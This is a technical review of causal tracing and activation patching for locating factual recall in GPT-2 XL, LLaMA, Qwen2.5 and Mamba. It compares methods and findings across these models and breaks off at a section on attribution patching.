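# Causal tracing of factual recall in newer transformers and state-space models

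## Causal tracing and what it found in GPT models

Causal tracing finds which parts of a language model's computation carry a fact to the model's answer. A researcher damages the prompt so that the model loses the right answer, restores one piece of the undamaged computation, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under this name and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to find where the model stores facts such as which city the Space Needle is in.

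In the original measurements on GPT models, MLP modules had the larger effect at the last token of the subject, and attention had the larger effect at the end of the prompt. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and confirmed the role of MLPs in GPT models. They also pointed out that the original findings came only from the GPT family.

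### Inside a transformer layer

A GPT-type model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this design in terms of a residual stream: each token has a running vector, and every layer adds its output to it. For token *i* at layer *l*:

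$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the running vector, *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention computes its output from the vectors of token *i* and the tokens before it. The MLP uses only the vector of token *i*. It multiplies this vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the vector of the last token.

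Only attention moves information between tokens, so in factual recall, anything the model computes at the subject must pass through attention to reach the end of the prompt. Each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so in "The Space Needle is in downtown", the MLPs at "Needle" add information without access to "is in downtown", the words that show which fact is being asked for.

### Three runs on one prompt

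Take that prompt, with "Seattle" as the correct next word. Causal tracing runs the model on it three times.

- **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher stores every internal vector and notes the probability of "Seattle".
- **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
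- **Restored run.** The model processes the same noisy embeddings again, but at one chosen token and layer the researcher overwrites the vector with its stored value from the clean run. All later computation then proceeds normally from this mixture of clean and damaged vectors.

If the probability of "Seattle" rises in the restored run, the copied vector held information that the noise had destroyed, in a form later layers could use. The researcher repeats the restoration for every token at every layer. The prompt has seven tokens ("Needle" splits into "Need" and "le") and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so each noise sample requires 336 restorations.

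The procedure needs a model that already answers correctly. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, traced GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL on judgements of plausibility, such as whether soil absorbs oil. The original models performed poorly and their traces had no pattern, but clear patterns appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the task. If a small new model gives a fainter trace than GPT-2 XL, the reason may therefore be only that it is bad at the task.

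### The indirect effect

The indirect effect (IE) of a vector is the rise in the correct answer's probability when the researcher restores that vector:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The total effect is the probability in the clean run minus the probability in the corrupted run. Averaging the indirect and total effects over many prompts gives the average indirect effect (AIE) and the average total effect.

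Some researchers divide the first quantity by the second:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.38 after one restoration. The plain indirect effect is 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.33. The normalised effect is 0.33 / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.60, so the restoration recovered 60% of the lost probability. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. A restoration that lowers the probability further gives a negative value.

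The two forms can rank facts differently. A second fact with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20 has a plain effect of only 0.15, but its normalised effect is again 0.60. Meng and colleagues reported plain differences, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used the normalised form. Their figures cannot be compared with the GPT-2 XL figures without conversion. The normalised effect becomes erratic when the damage hardly lowers the clean probability, because the denominator is then close to zero.

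### Noise corruption and subject swap

The example above uses noise corruption, the original method. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and repeated each trace with ten different samples. When they cut the noise to one standard deviation, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became so small that they could hardly detect the effect of any single vector.

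A subject swap replaces the subject with another real one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The replacement must have the same number of tokens so that each vector from the clean run has a matching position in the corrupted run. The corrupted run then has a definite answer, "Rome", and a successful restoration brings back "Paris".

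Zhang and Nanda recommend the swap wherever a suitable replacement exists. They worry that noise creates embeddings that never appeared in training, and so may disrupt the mechanism under study as well as hide the subject. Sen Sharma and colleagues followed this advice in their work on Mamba, a recurrent language model without attention, and swapped Michael Jordan for Pelé in a prompt about which sport the subject played.

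However, a swap can find only a narrower range of components, those that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping the names reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that register a political leader, or that prepare the name of a country as the answer, because they behave alike in both runs. The two methods can also give peaks of very different height in the same model.

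Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers use "causal tracing" both for the noise version alone and for any copying of clean vectors into a corrupted run. The broader practice is also called "activation patching".

### Why researchers restore several layers together

A researcher can restore either the running vector or only what one module adds to it. The running vector is a sum, so a clean copy from layer 15 includes everything the first 15 layers contributed at that token. The output of a single MLP is one term in that sum.

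Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. They took this as a sign that the model builds up the relevant information over many layers, so they restored ten adjacent layers together, from four below a central layer to five above it, and plotted the result at the central layer. A value plotted at layer 17 of their MLP map is the joint effect of restoring the MLP outputs in layers 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda advise reading all such results as joint effects.

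Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers may have a larger effect than restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers may perform a step together that none of them completes alone. Restoring a window may also keep all of its layers from adding damaged information to the residual stream, whereas after a single layer is restored, the next layer adds a damaged output again. Window sizes vary between studies (Hase and colleagues used five layers by default), and the size affects how sharp a peak looks.

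### What the GPT-2 XL experiment found

Meng and colleagues sampled 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a single running vector at the last subject token recovered up to 8.7 points on average, with the peak at layer 15. That is nearly half of the total effect, from one vector at one token. They called this region the early site. Within it they compared the modules, using the ten-layer windows:

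| What they restored at the last subject token | Highest AIE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Running vector, one layer | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | 1.6 |

In the last two rows, which compare like with like, MLPs had about four times the effect of attention. Attention had the stronger effect at the late site, which is the later layers at the last token of the prompt. Restoring a window of attention outputs centred on layer 32 there raised the probability to 16.5%, about eight percentage points above the corrupted run.

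Some facts depart from the average pattern. In a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. The prediction of Mitsubishi Electric's location depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". In some prompts no subject token stood out, and the prediction appeared to be a guess based on the rest of the sentence. Averaging over 1,000 prompts hides these differences. When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window for each prompt separately, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, close to the clean level.

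Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), and two open models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). MLPs again had strong effects at the last subject token in all of these models, although the peak fell at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers had a more visible effect at that token than it had in GPT-2, and they allowed that attention parameters might play a larger part in storing facts in those two models.

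### How to read the plots

Results usually appear as a grid, with one row for each token, one column for each layer, and a darker colour for a larger indirect effect. Studies often have separate grids for the running vector, MLP outputs and attention outputs. Hase and colleagues use the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", where noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Their grid shows MLP outputs with a window of ten layers. A dark cell in the row for "le" means that restoring the clean MLP outputs at that token, in the window around that column, brought back much of the probability.

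Some cells have fixed values regardless of what the model has learned. Any token before the subject has an effect of zero because the damage comes later in the prompt and cannot reach it. In the grid for the running vector, the cell for the last token at the last layer always recovers the full clean probability because the model reads its answer from that vector. The cells just before it are likely to be dark for much the same reason. Meng and colleagues therefore called the late site unsurprising and treated the early site as the discovery.

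A dark cell in the running-vector grid is also weak evidence of which layer produced the effect. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a clean vector from one layer already contains the results of the clean layers beneath it. The grids for individual modules are meant to separate these contributions.

### Three claims in the original result

Accounts of the GPT-2 XL experiment tend to treat three claims as one. Each claim needs different evidence, and results from a new model could support one without supporting the others.

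The first claim, that there are two sites, rests only on the running-vector grid. Researchers can therefore test it in any model that keeps a running vector for each token, even one without attention or MLPs.

The second claim is that MLPs dominate the early site. The evidence is the gap between 6.6 and 1.6 points and a severing experiment, in which Meng and colleagues restored the running vector while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. But restoration tests only whether a component is *sufficient* to bring the answer back, not whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron turns the combination into the answer. If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output recovers "Prize". Restoring the head's output does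 nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted, even though the circuit needs the head. Attention with a low score at the last subject token could therefore still do something necessary there, such as joining the pieces of a name.

The third claim, that the MLPs at the early site store the facts, goes furthest beyond what tracing measures. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs receive a vector identifying the subject and add remembered properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last token. But tracing intervenes on vectors during a run, whereas a stored fact is a property of the model's weights, and a vector can carry information that the weights at that layer did not supply. Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis separately with ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by changing one weight matrix, and took its success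 as support. Hase and colleagues later found that tracing results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. They concluded that tracing shows where a model's vectors carry a fact, which is a different question from where to change it.

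## Matching the parts of a new architecture to attention and MLP

Before tracing a new architecture, a researcher must decide which internal vectors to restore. To compare the results with those from GPT-2 XL, they must also decide which parts of the new model correspond to attention and which to the MLP. Both decisions are easy for LLaMA, Qwen and similar transformers. But Mamba has neither attention nor MLP layers, and no part of it fully matches either.

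Mamba, like GPT-2 XL, has a residual stream vector for every token at every layer, so this part is easy to match. The modules are harder to match. In a GPT model, an MLP processes one token at a time, adds its own output to the residual stream, and ends in the matrix that ROME edits. In Mamba, these three properties belong to different parts.

### LLaMA-type transformers

LLaMA-type transformers differ from GPT-2 in their gated MLP, rotary position embeddings, normalisation and lack of bias terms (Gu and Dao, 2023, *Mamba*). Many also use grouped-query attention.

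A gated MLP has three matrices, one more than the MLP in GPT-2:

$$m_i = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x_i) \otimes W_{\text{up}}\,x_i\big)$$

Here *x* is the normalised vector of token *i*, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that maps large negative numbers to almost zero and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The calculation still uses only one token.

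In attention, query and key vectors determine how much one token takes from another, and value vectors determine what it takes. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, so a layer might have 32 sets of queries but only 8 sets of keys and values. Of the seven models Choe and colleagues compare, only GPT-2 XL has ordinary multi-head attention, while the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use the grouped form. In both designs, the layer combines the results of its heads into one attention output for each token.

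GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer. Rotary models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so position matters only where attention compares two tokens. LLaMA's normalisation, RMSNorm, rescales a vector but skips the mean subtraction that GPT-2's LayerNorm does first.

Despite these changes, each layer still adds one attention output and one MLP output to the running vector, and causal tracing relies on this sum. Choe and colleagues use the same equation for all four model families. A researcher can therefore restore the running vector, the attention output or the MLP output in any of them.

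The size of the restoration window needs more care. A window of ten adjacent layers covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than half of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so it can hardly distinguish early layers from late ones in the smaller model.

### The Mamba block, step by step

Mamba is a stack of identical blocks. Gu and Dao started from a gated MLP and inserted a short convolution and a state-space model into one of its two branches. In their configuration, two blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer of the same width. Layer numbers are therefore not directly comparable between the two architectures, and a window of ten Mamba blocks has about as many parameters as five transformer layers.

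In the notation of Sen Sharma and colleagues, the block at layer *l* computes the following for token *i*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_i &= W_a\, h_i^{(l-1)} && \text{input projection}\\
c_i &= \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(a_{i-3},\dots,a_i)\big) && \text{short convolution}\\
s_i &= \mathrm{SSM}(c_1,\dots,c_i) && \text{selective recurrence}\\
g_i &= \mathrm{SiLU}\big(W_g\, h_i^{(l-1)}\big) && \text{gate}\\
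o_i &= W_o\,(s_i \otimes g_i) && \text{product and output projection}\\
h_i^{(l)} &= h_i^{(l-1)} + o_i && \text{addition to the residual stream}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *a* is the result of the input projection, not the attention output as in the transformer equation. The equations omit the normalisation before each block.

The input projection, W_a, maps the token's residual-stream vector to a vector twice as wide. At this point, the block has not yet combined information from different tokens.

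**Short convolution.** For each channel (entry of the vector), the convolution computes a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it. The weights are the same for every prompt. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", split into the same seven tokens as before, the convolution at "le" combines "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", so a single layer can bring together the whole name. At "downtown" it combines "le", "is", "in" and "downtown", which provides a direct route from the last subject token to the end of the prompt.

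**Selective recurrence.** For each channel, the block has a memory *z*, a short list of numbers that it updates at every token:

$$z_i = e^{\Delta_i A}\, z_{i-1} + \Delta_i B_i\, c_i, \qquad s_i = C_i^{\top} z_i$$

In this equation, *c* and *s* are single numbers, the values of one channel. *A* contains negative numbers that are the same for every prompt. The block recomputes Δ, *B* and *C* at each token from the full vector *c*, which is why Gu and Dao call the recurrence selective. *B* controls what the block writes to the memory, and *C* controls what it reads out. Δ is always positive. A large Δ erases most of the memory and gives the current token a large weight, while a small Δ leaves the memory almost unchanged.

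Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case the update becomes

$$z_i = (1 - r_i)\, z_{i-1} + r_i\, c_i$$

where *r* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *r* is 0.9 at "le" and 0.05 at each of the three tokens after it. At the end of the prompt, the memory still holds 0.9 × 0.95³, or about 77%, of the value from "le". If *r* were 0.5 at those three tokens, only about 11% would remain.

The formula given here for *z* is the one in the released code, which a researcher needs to recompute the recurrence by hand. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original paper reports a more complicated factor in place of Δ*B*, but that the code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses Δ*B*.

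A separate matrix, W_g, computes the gate *g* from the same running vector. The gate does not pass through the convolution or the recurrence, so within the block it depends only on the current token.

**Product.** The block multiplies *s* and *g* channel by channel. Where *g* is close to zero, the value of *s* hardly influences the output.

The output projection W_o maps the product back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the result, *o*, to the stream. This is the only term a Mamba block adds at each token, whereas a transformer layer adds two.

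### Which states to restore

Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the running vector and, in separate experiments, *s*, *g* and *o*. In one respect *s* is a good choice for comparison with attention, because restoring either *s* or an attention output at one token affects other tokens only through later layers. For example, restoring *s* at "le" changes what the block adds at "le", but later tokens in the same layer still receive the damaged memory.

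A researcher could restore the memory *z* instead. A clean *z* at "le" affects every later token in the same layer, and it also contains information about the tokens before "le". The closest equivalent in a transformer is the full set of keys and values for the prompt so far, but that set grows with the prompt and holds each token separately, whereas *z* has a fixed size and blends the tokens together. Storing or replacing *z* also requires different code, because Gu and Dao's implementation keeps *z* in a small, fast part of the GPU for speed and writes only the outputs to main memory.

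Researchers can also intervene on the convolution. *Towards Universality* (2024) examines how Mamba continues a repeated pair, where the model should predict "B" after "A B ... A". It uses path patching, which replaces a state and lets the change reach the output only along chosen routes. Replacing the recurrent memory had the largest effect at layer 17. The convolution in that layer combined "A" and "B" at the token after "B", before the recurrence carried them further.

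*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports something similar for a task where the model must work out who receives an object, as in "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". Its evidence suggests that the convolution in layer 39 shifts names one position forward. If the same happens in factual recall, some information about the subject will enter the recurrence one token after the subject ends. A trace that restores *s* only at the last subject token could miss this information.

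### Candidate counterparts and where they fail

| Part of Mamba | Possible counterpart | Why it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, output of the recurrence | Attention output | It contains information from earlier tokens | It also carries the current token's own content, and the gate rescales it before it reaches the residual stream |
| *c*, output of the convolution | Attention to neighbouring tokens | It combines up to four tokens | Its weights do not depend on the prompt, and it acts only through *s* |
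| *g*, the gate | MLP output | Within the block, it depends on one token only | It multiplies *s* and adds no term of its own |
| W_o, the output projection | Last matrix of the MLP | It converts a wide vector into the term that the block adds | Its input includes information from earlier tokens |
| *o*, output of the block | Attention and MLP outputs together | It is everything the layer adds | Restoring it restores both *s* and *g* |

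The match between *s* and attention is the most natural one in the table, but *s* contains more than the past. Substituting the memory update into the formula for *s* gives two terms:

$$s_i = C_i^{\top} e^{\Delta_i A}\, z_{i-1} \;+\; \Delta_i\,(C_i^{\top} B_i)\, c_i$$

The term with *z* comes from the memory of earlier tokens, and the term with *c* comes from the current position. An attention output can also include the current token, since a token attends to itself, but a transformer layer has an MLP that gives the token's own content a separate route to the residual stream. In Mamba, that content must pass through *s*. If restoring *s* at the last subject token brings back the answer, the information may have come from earlier tokens through the recurrence or from that token itself.

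The proportions differ between channels. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) sorted channels by how quickly their memory fades and classed the third that fade fastest as context-independent, because these channels concentrate on local information. A researcher using the simple match would count even these channels as attention.

Restoring only the term with *c* would not solve the problem, because the convolution has already mixed up to three earlier tokens into it. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that the SiLU function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate how much each one contributes to *c*.

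The gate has the opposite weakness. It depends on a single token, as an MLP does, but it can only scale what *s* contains. An example with one channel shows why this matters for restoration:

| Restored from the clean run | *s* | *g* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *s* only | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| *g* only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Restoring *s* alone raises the product by 1, and restoring *g* alone raises it by 1.5. Restoring both raises it by 5.5, 3 more than the separate gains combined. So *g* could score low on its own but have a large effect when *s* is also restored. A transformer layer instead adds its attention and MLP outputs, so overwriting both changes the running vector by exactly the sum of the separate changes.

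This also complicates attempts to isolate the effect of W_o. Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted the indirect effects of *s* and *g* from that of *o*, and attributed the remainder to W_o. But W_o is the same matrix in the clean and corrupted runs, and a restored *s* or *g* already passes through it. The remainder includes the joint effect of *s* and *g*, so it is weak evidence about W_o.

W_o can be compared with the last matrix of an MLP because a Mamba block without its convolution and recurrence would be close to a gated MLP, with W_g in place of W_gate, W_a in place of W_up and W_o in place of W_down. The shape of W_o also fits, since it narrows the vector, while W_a and W_g widen it. Sen Sharma and colleagues considered W_g as well, because its output bypasses the convolution and the recurrence. Besides comparing the designs, they tried to edit facts in all three matrices.

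Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, divide the block differently. They treat the convolution, recurrence and gate together as one attention-like operation, and compare only the linear projections at the block's input and output to MLP layers. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) had earlier described the recurrence alone as a form of attention. Wolf and colleagues found that their broader version better identified which parts of the input had influenced a prediction.

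Their version is less suited to deciding whether Mamba divides factual recall between two kinds of module. It assigns the gate to attention, even though the gate does not mix tokens, and leaves only linear maps on the MLP side. Almost any strong effect inside the block would then count as an effect of attention. Results for Mamba are easier to interpret when researchers report them for *s*, *g* and *o* by name and say which property of attention or the MLP they are comparing.

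### Later versions of Mamba

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) simplified the recurrence for Mamba-2 so that all the channels in a group, typically 64 or 128 of them, share one rate of forgetting. The Mamba-2 block computes Δ, *B* and *C* directly from its input instead of from *c*. It also normalises the product of *s* and *g* before W_o, so restoring some channels changes the scale of others.

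In Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues found they could remove the short convolution. The new recurrence adds a separate term for the previous token to each memory update, so neighbouring tokens still mix. A researcher can no longer restore or block that mixing separately at *c* and would have to intervene in the recurrence.

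## Restoration experiments on LLaMA, Qwen and other newer transformers

Researchers can trace LLaMA, Qwen and similar transformers almost exactly as Meng and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues made the widest comparison, tracing 17 models. In LLaMA models, as in GPT models, early-layer MLPs had a strong effect at the last subject token. In Qwen2.5 models, early-layer attention also had a strong effect at that token.

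It is less certain whether attention or MLPs have the larger effect in Qwen2.5. Choe and colleagues rank attention first in their abstract. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) also report an effect from early attention in Qwen2.5-7B, but find a larger one from MLPs.

### Seventeen models from four families

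Choe and colleagues compared GPT models with LLaMA models, Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek distillations. The distillations are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on text generated by its larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Family | Models | Layers | Strong early-layer effects at the last subject token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL; GPT-J (0.124 to 6 billion parameters) | 12, 24, 36, 48; 28 | MLP; in GPT-2 Large also attention |
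| LLaMA | 3.2-1B, 3.2-3B, 3.1-8B | 16, 28, 32 | MLP |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B | 24, 28, 36, 28, 48 | MLP and attention |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations of Qwen | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 28, 28, 48 | MLP and attention |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of LLaMA | 8B | 32 | MLP |

The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of about 22,000 facts that Meng and colleagues compiled. Each record contains a subject, a prompt, the true answer and a false alternative. Choe and colleagues gave the models only the subject and the relation, as in "The Space Needle is in", and used 100 prompts that the model completed correctly. They added noise whose standard deviation was three times that of the subject embeddings in the dataset, restored clean module outputs, and averaged the plain indirect effect over the prompts.

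The experiment is better suited to locating an effect than to measuring its size. It used a hundred prompts, a tenth of the number Meng and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL. The results appear as heat maps without numerical values, so readers have to compare effects by eye. Choe and colleagues adapted Meng and colleagues' code but do not state how many adjacent layers they restored together.

GPT-2 Large is the exception in the GPT family because its early attention modules, as well as its MLPs, contributed significantly at the last subject token. Size does not explain this, because neither the smaller GPT-2 Medium nor the larger GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern. A small number of layers does not explain it either, because Choe and colleagues found no clear attention effect at that token in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium or LLaMA-3.2-3B, which all have fewer layers than GPT-2 Large.

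Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-2 Large, but they noticed more early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. So different GPT models stand out in the two studies, although both included GPT-2 Large and GPT-J. Differences in the prompts, the noise or the number of restored layers probably explain some of this. A moderate attention effect in one study of one model is therefore weak evidence about that model. The Qwen result is more convincing because it recurs across five sizes and in other researchers' experiments.

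Park and Jo provide independent support for the LLaMA result. They studied masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one, and traced LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as an ordinary next-word predictor for comparison. They started from 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected for tracing and kept those that the model answered correctly. When restoring MLP or attention modules, they used windows of ten layers, as in the GPT-2 XL experiment. The early site at the last subject token depended mainly on MLPs, and the late site mainly on attention. This division matches the one in GPT-2 XL, even though LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct has a gated MLP, rotary position embeddings and grouped-query attention.

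### Models trained further from LLaMA and Qwen

Like their base models, the DeepSeek distillations based on Qwen had strong early effects of both attention and MLPs, and the one based on LLaMA had no clear attention effect at the last subject token. Choe and colleagues conclude that the distillations recall facts in much the same way as their base models.

This comparison separates the effect of the base model from the effect of later training. All four distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1 but did not all show the same pattern, so whatever produces the early attention effect in Qwen is probably present before distillation. The evidence for LLaMA is weaker because it comes from only one distilled model. The results also do not show how DeepSeek-R1 itself recalls facts, because Choe and colleagues did not trace it and it is a much larger model with a different design.

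SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 trained further on sequences mixing text with speech tokens (short codes for pieces of sound), gives a similar result. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced both SpiritLM and the original Llama 2 with text prompts. They used the same collection of facts as Park and Jo, but their looser filter accepted answers such as "Rome, Italy" where the expected answer was "Rome". Their maps average over 754 prompts and divide each prompt into six positions, including the first, middle and last subject tokens and the last token of the prompt.

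In Llama 2, restoration had strong effects at the subject tokens, especially in the MLPs, and at the last token in the upper layers. SpiritLM showed nearly the same pattern on text, so training on speech had preserved it. When the same facts were presented as speech, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse.

Modica and colleagues plotted the effects on a logarithmic scale, which makes small effects easier to see but shrinks the visible gap between large and small ones. The maps are therefore good evidence that the sites are in the same places in both models, but weaker evidence of how much larger the MLP effects are than the attention effects.

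### How strong early attention is in Qwen2.5

Choe and colleagues report in their abstract that, in Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to factual recall than MLPs do. In the appendix, which adds four more sizes of Qwen2.5, however, they conclude that both kinds of module contribute and that the models use them jointly.

The restoration results fit the appendix better. The main text reports notably high values for early attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no numbers that rank these values against those for MLPs. The paper's case for putting attention first also draws on knockout experiments and on how the restoration effect is spread over the layers. This spread is measured with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is low when all layers have similar effects and high when a few layers have most of the effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distillation, the attention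 effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer.

An effect can be concentrated in a few layers but still be small in total. Suppose restoring attention in four successive layers recovers 0, 8, 0 and 0 percentage points, while restoring the MLPs recovers 4 points in each layer. Attention has the higher peak and the higher Gini coefficient, but its effects add up to only 8 points, compared with 16 for the MLPs. Which component ranks first in the same model can therefore depend on whether a researcher compares peaks or sums.

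Liu and colleagues calculated such a sum. They traced Qwen2.5-7B over 1,000 prompts, with noise of three standard deviations, to decide how to divide an edit between attention and MLPs. Attention had its strongest effect in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject, and the effect then fell sharply. MLPs had their strongest effect in the middle layers, mainly at the last subject token. Liu and colleagues measured the recovery both as a change in the answer's probability and as a normalised logit difference:

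$$\mathrm{LD}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a common wrong answer. The formula has the same form as the normalised indirect effect.

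They then added up the normalised effects over the layers and calculated the share that belonged to attention:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{\text{attention layers}} \mathrm{LD}_{\text{norm}}}{\sum_{\text{MLP layers}} \mathrm{LD}_{\text{norm}} + \sum_{\text{attention layers}} \mathrm{LD}_{\text{norm}}}$$

On this basis, Liu and colleagues set α to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, which makes the MLP total more than twice the attention total. For Mistral-7B they set it to 0.1, which makes the MLP total nine times the attention total. They write that attention plays an "equally critical role" in storing knowledge, but their own shares suggest a smaller role, especially in Mistral. The Mistral value is also the main published evidence on that model. It suggests that Mistral is closer to LLaMA than to Qwen, although a single summed share cannot show at which tokens the effects occurred.

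Liu and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layers to edit in Qwen2.5-7B. They picked MLP layers 4 to 8 and attention layers 2 to 4, all in the first third of the model's 28 layers, so the description "middle layers" also needs some care. The attention and MLP sites may therefore be only a few layers apart.

Park and Jo reached a similar ranking with a different set of facts. They traced LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same way and described MLPs as the primary contributor at the early site in both models. In Qwen, early attention made a secondary contribution.

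They also checked whether a model's confidence affects the trace. The average clean probability of the correct answer was 0.71 in LLaMA and 0.49 in Qwen, so an unadjusted comparison could mistake a difference in confidence for a difference in mechanism. Park and Jo divided each model's facts into thirds by clean probability and measured the highest recovery at the early site:

| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
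|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |

The peak was highest for the most confident third of facts, but it stayed at the last subject token in the early to middle layers. Park and Jo also sorted the facts into nine ranges of clean probability, from 0.1 upwards, and Qwen had the higher peak in seven of them. Qwen's additional attention effect therefore does not come with a weaker early site, and both models carry much of the recoverable information about a fact through the last subject token.

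Together, the three studies are good evidence that early attention in Qwen2.5 has an effect at the last subject token that is hard to see in LLaMA, but not that this effect exceeds that of MLPs. It might still do so at some model sizes, since Liu and colleagues and Park and Jo traced only the 7B model.

Choe and colleagues' suggestion that the early attention modules in Qwen *store* facts is also doubtful. Noise corruption damages every token of the subject. In the clean run, attention at the last token of "Space Needle" combines information from all tokens of the name. Copying this clean output into the corrupted run restores a usable description of the Space Needle to the residual stream. MLPs in later layers could then supply "Seattle". Attention would have a high indirect effect even if only the weights of those MLPs stored the connection between the tower and the city.

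Liu and colleagues found that early attention also matters at the middle subject tokens. This fits this explanation, because a model has to assemble the name there as well. Their own proposal is that attention first identifies the subject and then passes the information on. However, assembling a name from several tokens cannot be the whole explanation, since Choe and colleagues still found the Qwen pattern when every subject was a single token.

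The same caution applies to MLPs in the earliest layers. Their clean outputs also contain information about which word the noise has hidden, so restoring them could help the model identify the subject without supplying the fact.

### Attribution patching of Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Restoration is slow because every module and token needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. A gradient shows how much a chosen measure *L* would change if each entry of a vector changed very slightly. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the clean and corrupted vectors gives an estimate of what restoration would do:

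$$L(H_{\text{clean}}) - L(H_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx \nabla L(H_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot (H_{\text{clean}} - H_{\text{corrupted}})$$

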